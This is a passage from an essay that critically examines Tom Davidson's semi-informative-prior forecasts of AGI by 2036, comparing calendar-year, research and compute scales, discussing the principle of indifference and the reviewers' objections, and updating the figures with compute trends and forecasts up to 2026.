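The 15% for compute is an average of four models, and only two of them start in 1956, as the calendar and research models do, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two central figures. The two that start in 1956 give 11% and 12%. The other two ignore all failures before AI systems reached a certain level of compute, and they give about 18% and 22%. So part of the rise from 8% to 15% comes from ignoring most of the past failures. The models that start in 1956 also require an estimate of how far the price of compute has fallen since then, and Davidson gives inconsistent figures of 11 and 13.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The fourth model uses neither figure, and its arithmetic is simple enough to show in full.

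### Twenty orders of magnitude

This model uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so the interval from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP gets the same probability as the interval from 10^40 to 10^41. The distribution needs a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, Davidson assumes that developers will have to run a system with the computing power of a human brain for at least two weeks to get it working. Two weeks is about a million seconds, and he takes the brain to need about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives 10^21 FLOP. The upper bound, 10^41 FLOP, is his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson calls these biological hypotheses highly speculative.

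He sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10^41 FLOP and spreads the remaining 80% evenly over the twenty orders of magnitude below that, so each gets 4%. By his count, AI developers had covered 2.7 of them without success by 2020, when the largest system was the language model GPT-3. Ruling these out and scaling up the rest raises the probability for each remaining order of magnitude from 4% to about 4.5%.

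To forecast compute in 2036, Davidson assumes that its price will fall by a factor of 100. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. If the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude, and if it costs $100 billion, by 6.3. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%, in the first case and 6.3 × 4.5%, or 28%, in the second.

Davidson does not calculate what happens if we spread the probability uniformly over FLOP themselves, but we can do so from his numbers. We keep the same two ends, the same 80% and the higher spending forecast. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. With prices 100 times lower and spending about 22,000 times higher, the largest system of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^29. This is 6.5 trillionths of 10^41, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 80% of that, or about 5 in a trillion. With the lower spending forecast, the probability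 is a thousand times smaller.

So two people could agree about the brain, evolution, prices and budgets, and one would say 28% while the other said 0.0000000005%. In the cube factory, switching from side to volume only reduced the probability from 1/2 to 1/8. The gap is much wider here because the range covers twenty orders of magnitude. On an even scale, nine tenths of the range lies between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP, and the amounts developers could reach by 2036 take up only a tiny fraction at the bottom.

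Choosing a logarithmic scale does not settle the answer either. In an appendix, Davidson considers someone who knows that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each order of magnitude is one trial and v = 1, his update rule makes AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 FLOP. A log-uniform distribution with the same ends and the same 90% gives only 13.5% by that point. Under the update rule, each failed trial makes success in the next one less likely, because the task now looks harder, whereas under the log-uniform distribution it makes success more likely, because AGI must lie somewhere and fewer places are left. This is why Davidson's 4% rose to 4.5%. He recommends the log-uniform distribution only to people who are confident about the upper end.

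### When years and compute agree

Years and FLOP look like very different things to be ignorant about, but they can lead to the same forecast. This happens when a straight line relates time to the logarithm of compute, as it does centimetres to inches. If compute grows at a constant exponential rate g from a starting amount C₀, then after t years it is C = C₀e^(gt), and its logarithm is

ln C = ln C₀ + gt.

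This is a straight line in t, so compute grows by the same ratio over equal numbers of years. A distribution that is log-uniform in compute is therefore uniform in years, provided the two ranges have matching endpoints. The constant growth rate is also why Davidson's research trials came at a constant number per year.

In his higher spending forecast, compute grows by 6.3 orders of magnitude in sixteen years. At that pace, it would cover the remaining 17.3 orders of magnitude in about 44 years and reach 10^41 FLOP around 2064. Given that GPT-3 was not AGI, the log-uniform model assigns about 78% to this range. If we spread that 78% evenly over the 44 years instead, a comparison he does not make, the first sixteen years get 28%, the same as under the log-uniform model.

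The two scales disagree when growth speeds up or slows down. Davidson notes that spending on the largest training runs had recently grown more than tenfold every two years, but he assumes that after 2036 spending stays flat while the price of compute halves every two and a half years. Compute would then grow by only about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, less than a third of the earlier pace, and would not reach 10^41 FLOP until about 2127. A distribution that is log-uniform in compute still gives a 28% probability of AGI by 2036. If we instead spread the same 78% evenly over the 107 years from 2020 to 2127, the first sixteen years get only about 12%. With the lower spending forecast, the probability by 2036 is 15% when spread over compute and 9% when spread over years.

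Both forecasters in this example agree on how much compute there will be each year. They disagree only about whether AGI is more likely to arrive in a year when compute grows quickly than in a year when it grows slowly.

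## Is there a good reason to prefer one scale?

The two forecasters agree about how fast compute will grow, so better information about budgets and chip prices will not settle their disagreement. Perhaps ignorance is itself a reason to prefer one scale. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys thought so for quantities that must be positive, and Jaynes later defended the same rule with an argument much like the one he made about chords.

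Suppose we know only that a quantity x is positive, and someone else measures it in a unit a times smaller, so their number is ax. Let f be our density for x and g be their density for ax. Both describe the same quantity, so f(x) = a g(ax). If neither of us knows anything about its size, f and g must be the same function. Then f(x) = a f(ax) for every a, and setting x = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. The density is therefore proportional to 1/x, which is the log-uniform distribution.

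This rule removes the conflict in the cube factory. If the sides range from 0.25 cm to 2 cm, they cover three doublings, two of them below 1 cm, so the probability of a side below 1 cm is 2/3. The areas cover six doublings, four of them below 1 cm², and the volumes cover nine, six of them below 1 cm³, so the probability is 2/3 for these too. The results agree because squaring or cubing a number multiplies its logarithm by a constant, so equal intervals on the logarithmic scale stay equal.

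But I chose the smallest cube arbitrarily. With a minimum of 0.5 cm the answer is 1/2, and with a minimum of 0.1 cm it is 77%. With no minimum at all, each halving of the size would need the same share of the probability, and infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to 1.

The upper end matters just as much for AGI. Davidson's log-uniform estimate of 28% by 2036 assumed an upper end of 10^41 FLOP. If we lower it to 10^35, the same 80% is spread over fourteen orders of magnitude instead of twenty. After accounting for the failures up to 2020, each remaining order of magnitude gets 6.8% instead of 4.5%, and the forecast for 2036 rises to 43%.

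The end-points also weaken the argument for 1/x. Changing the unit changes the numbers at the ends of the range too. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2 cm is the same as one from 0 to 20 mm, so each cube's probability is the same in either unit. Once the range has ends, then, the uniform distribution passes the test as well. Ignorance of the unit singles out the log-uniform distribution only when the range has no ends, and in that case the log-uniform isn't a proper probability distribution.

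The rule also doesn't specify which positive quantity to apply it to. The number of years from 1956 to AGI is positive too. Suppose compute grows as Davidson assumed in his higher spending forecast and then slows, reaching 10^41 FLOP in 2127. If we take the 78% that the log-uniform model leaves for the period up to 2127 and spread it in proportion to 1/x, where x is years since 1956, we get an 18% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 28%. If we think of a date rather than a waiting time, there is no natural year zero, so shifting the calendar should make no difference. This leads to a uniform distribution and a 12% chance, which comes from an invariance argument just as the other two numbers do.

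Davidson says his investigation made him distrust priors based on simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. He recommends looking at how long comparable projects took.

### A model of research

For research, Davidson gets his scale from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, new ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes only that φ is less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, technology would grow at the rate δL, so growth would speed up whenever the number of researchers rose. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly steady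 rate.

If we ignore the small amount of technology at the start, the solution is

A = [(1 − φ)δR]^(1/(1 − φ)),

where R is the total number of researcher-years so far. Technology is therefore a power of total research. With φ = 1/2, for example, A grows as R², and 1% more research improves technology by about 2%. For any φ below 1, equal ratios of research produce equal ratios of technology.

Davidson also assumes that each 1% advance in technology has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI. It follows that each 1% increase in total research does too, which is his preferred trial definition. He acknowledges that this assumption is not trivial, since one could equally suppose that each *absolute* advance has the same chance. He prefers percentages because he thinks each 1% advance involves a similar amount of qualitative progress, and because he is unsure of AGI's difficulty by several orders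 of magnitude. Treating equal absolute amounts of research as trials would put nearly all the probability within one or two orders of magnitude of effort and, with research growing exponentially, most of it within about twenty years.

I don't think the result still expresses only ignorance, because Jones's equation is a claim about how research works, and economic history could refute it. But the equation has no term for AGI, so it can't support the second assumption. That assumption applies the principle of indifference again, this time to the logarithm of technology, so we still have to choose a scale, but for technology instead of research.

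The model gives no reason to prefer research to compute either. Davidson writes the same equation with the growth of the largest training run in place of the growth in the number of researchers, and makes each 1% increase in compute a trial. To connect the two, he has to say how many doublings of compute count as equal to one doubling of research. He takes a rough figure from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research had roughly doubled. He uses 5, which gives a 13% probability of AGI by 2036 with his higher spending forecast and a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year. Using 1 instead would give 22%, and using 10 would give 8%.

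### Averaging over the scales

Davidson keeps all three scales. He gives each a starting weight, gives another to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and updates the weights on the fact that nobody had built AGI by 2020. Under his central calendar-year rule, the probability of 64 failures was 299/363, or 82%. Under the research rule it was about 65%, because faster growth meant that the same years contained about 159 trials. Someone who began with equal confidence in those two rules would now give 56% to the calendar-year rule and 44% to the research rule.

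| Starting weight | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| AGI is impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Probability of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |

The low and high cases also change other inputs, such as the first-trial probability and the date from which failures count.

Davidson says he set the weights by intuition. He thought compute deserved less weight because it needs more speculation, but that research and compute deserved more because they use more information, and he found these considerations about equally persuasive. His method is very close to Shackel's proposal of averaging Bertrand's three answers, and it has the same weakness, because the list of scales could be longer. An earlier draft counted each 1% fall in the price of compute as a trial, and adding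 that as a fourth scale would have changed the average. Unlike in Bertrand's problem, evidence can shift the weights, but 64 years of it moved the first two weights only from 50–50 to 56–44.

Updating the weights can also have odd effects. Suppose we count each calendar year as a trial and begin with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. A first-trial probability of 1/50 then gives a 7.9% probability of AGI by 2036, but the more optimistic 1/10 gives only 5.9%. This is because 64 failures are more surprising to someone who expected quick success, and raise their probability that AGI is impossible to 67%.

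### Keeping more than one prior

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed the report, objected that the final average, 7.3% in the version they read, was too precise. They thought the decimal place hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the answer. They wanted a wider range, and suggested that perhaps no single probability is permissible on evidence like this.

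The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, called the report the most serious attempt at such a forecast that he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet on its conclusions. He too disliked the use of a single probability. If we know that a coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2, and if we know nothing about its bias, symmetry still gives 1/2, although we know much less. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, describes this difference using Keynes's term "weight", the amount of evidence behind a probability. He argues that when the weight is low, the prior is imprecise and new evidence easily overturns it.

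John Norton goes further in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), arguing that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. If we know nothing, we should take the same attitude to a possibility as to each of its parts. For example, we should be no more confident that a cube's side is below 1 cm than that it is below 0.5 cm. Probabilities cannot work this way, because the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. On Norton's view, the principle of indifference is sound, and the paradoxes arise from expressing ignorance as a probability.

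A less radical step is to use a set of priors. Each member is an ordinary distribution, and we report the range of answers, such as 4% to 15% for Davidson's three central estimates. But someone must decide what belongs in the set. If we admit every possible distribution, the range runs from 0 to 1, and inconclusive evidence can never narrow it, because some members will always start too close to 0 or 1 for that evidence to shift them noticeably. Even adding just the uniform distribution over FLOP would bring the lower end of the range close to zero. Franklin thinks we can exclude some priors on logical grounds. He notes that if uniform distributions over a quantity and over its square are both reasonable, it doesn't follow that a uniform distribution over its hundredth power is reasonable too.

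Using a set of priors also makes decisions harder, as Davidson illustrated in his reply to Halpern. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally weighted priors, four are certain that AGI is far off and one is certain that it is near. Averaging them gives investing an expected value of 3/5, which is less than 1, so we should not invest. Halpern prefers a rule that limits regret, the gap between what we get and the best we could have got. The worst regret is 1 if we invest and 2 if we don't, so by this rule we should invest. The rule protects us against the bad case, but it also gives one unusual prior a great deal of influence, so it matters more which priors are in the set.

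An averager still faces the difficulty, because the decision depends on the upper end of the range. With these payoffs, investing is better whenever the probability that AGI is near exceeds 1/3. If "near" means by 2036, the log-uniform estimate is 28% with an upper end of 10^41 FLOP, which is too low to justify investing, and 43% with an upper end of 10^35 FLOP, which is high enough.

Davidson accepted that merging the priors into one makes sense only for someone who maximises expected value. He said he wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would take a much larger project. When a forum commenter later described all three academic reviews as strongly negative, he answered that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had objected to the precision of his estimate and had not called it too high or too low. He was right, but the objection is still serious because the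 only product of his analysis is a number.

### Does the model have the right shape?

The remaining reviewer, the economist Robin Hanson, worried about the shape of the distribution. Davidson's basic model makes success most likely on the first trial and less likely with every failure. If the true distribution is a hump, with little chance of success at first, the model will differ from it most at the early end. A forecast of about 8% concerns that end, so Hanson would have trusted the model more for estimating a median.

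A reader on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint more bluntly, arguing that it makes no sense to give every attempt at an invention the same chance of complete success, because the earliest attempts have essentially none. Another reader answered that Edison tried thousands of filament materials more or less blindly. The first replied that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however many of them tried, and that Edison came very late, when most of the prerequisites existed.

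I think the objection is right about the early years, but it weakens the forecast for 2036 less than one might expect. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that success is very unlikely at first, while keeping the probability of success within the first hundred years the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 in the basic model, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the 1950s to later decades. However, Davidson made no assumption in these models about how many achievements are already complete, and someone who knew that several difficult ones remained should give a lower figure.

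Halpern also worried about events that no list of inputs would include. A government might turn against AI research, for instance, or one country might attack another to stop it getting AGI first. Davidson agreed that he had probably left out such considerations and described his result as one perspective among several.

### What has happened since 2021

Davidson's lower spending forecast implied that the largest training run of 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. It also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, a rate that would close the remaining gap in about two months. Some other system may already have closed it, but estimates for individual models are too rough to tell. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, Epoch AI gives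 a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nearly all the growth that Davidson cautiously allowed for sixteen years took about five. He had also assumed that the largest run would cost $100 million in 2036, but the most expensive runs already cost hundreds of millions, according to the Epoch AI estimates charted in Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

This affects the two scales very differently. Suppose nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. The calendar forecast for 2036 then drops from 4.2% to 2.9%, since there are five more years of failure and five fewer years left. On the compute scale, developers have covered another 3.2 orders of magnitude without success, and the log-uniform prior now gives each remaining order of magnitude a 5.2% probability. If compute stopped at Davidson's lower level, the probability of AGI by 2036 would be below 1%. If it reached his higher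 level of 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP, the probability would be 16%, and with fivefold growth a year, compute would reach that level around 2030 rather than in 2036.

The five years without AGI are only weak evidence about which scale is better. The probability of that outcome was about 99% on the calendar scale and 86% on the compute scale, so someone who gave the two scales equal weight in 2020 should now give the calendar scale 54% and the compute scale 46%. The largest training run has also become a poorer measure of progress. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies turned to training existing models to reason, which for a time brought similar gains with a tiny fraction of the compute.

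Davidson calculated in 2021 that his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. Most forecasters have instead come to expect AGI sooner. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about fifty years away to about five in a five-year period. He also cites individual forecasts for slightly different milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who is usually sceptical of short timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord also notes that a February article in *Nature* argued that current systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar a bit higher, but thinks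 the matter is open to debate.

Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 50% takes evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Switching from Davidson's calendar estimate to his compute estimate changes the odds by a factor of only about 4. For a forecaster who thinks AGI by 2036 is more likely than not, what AI systems can now do has therefore mattered much more than the choice between those two priors. Franklin's account of low-weight priors would lead us to expect this. But the forecasters still disagree despite the evidence, and their medians are partly judgement too.

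Ord treats the disagreement as a reason for a broad distribution, and says we could do a lot worse than mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, twelve years away, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Spreading his uncertainty evenly over the years in that range would put the median about 51 years away, while giving equal ratios equal probability would put it about 17 years away. His median is much closer to 17, although he doesn't derive his forecast from a rule.
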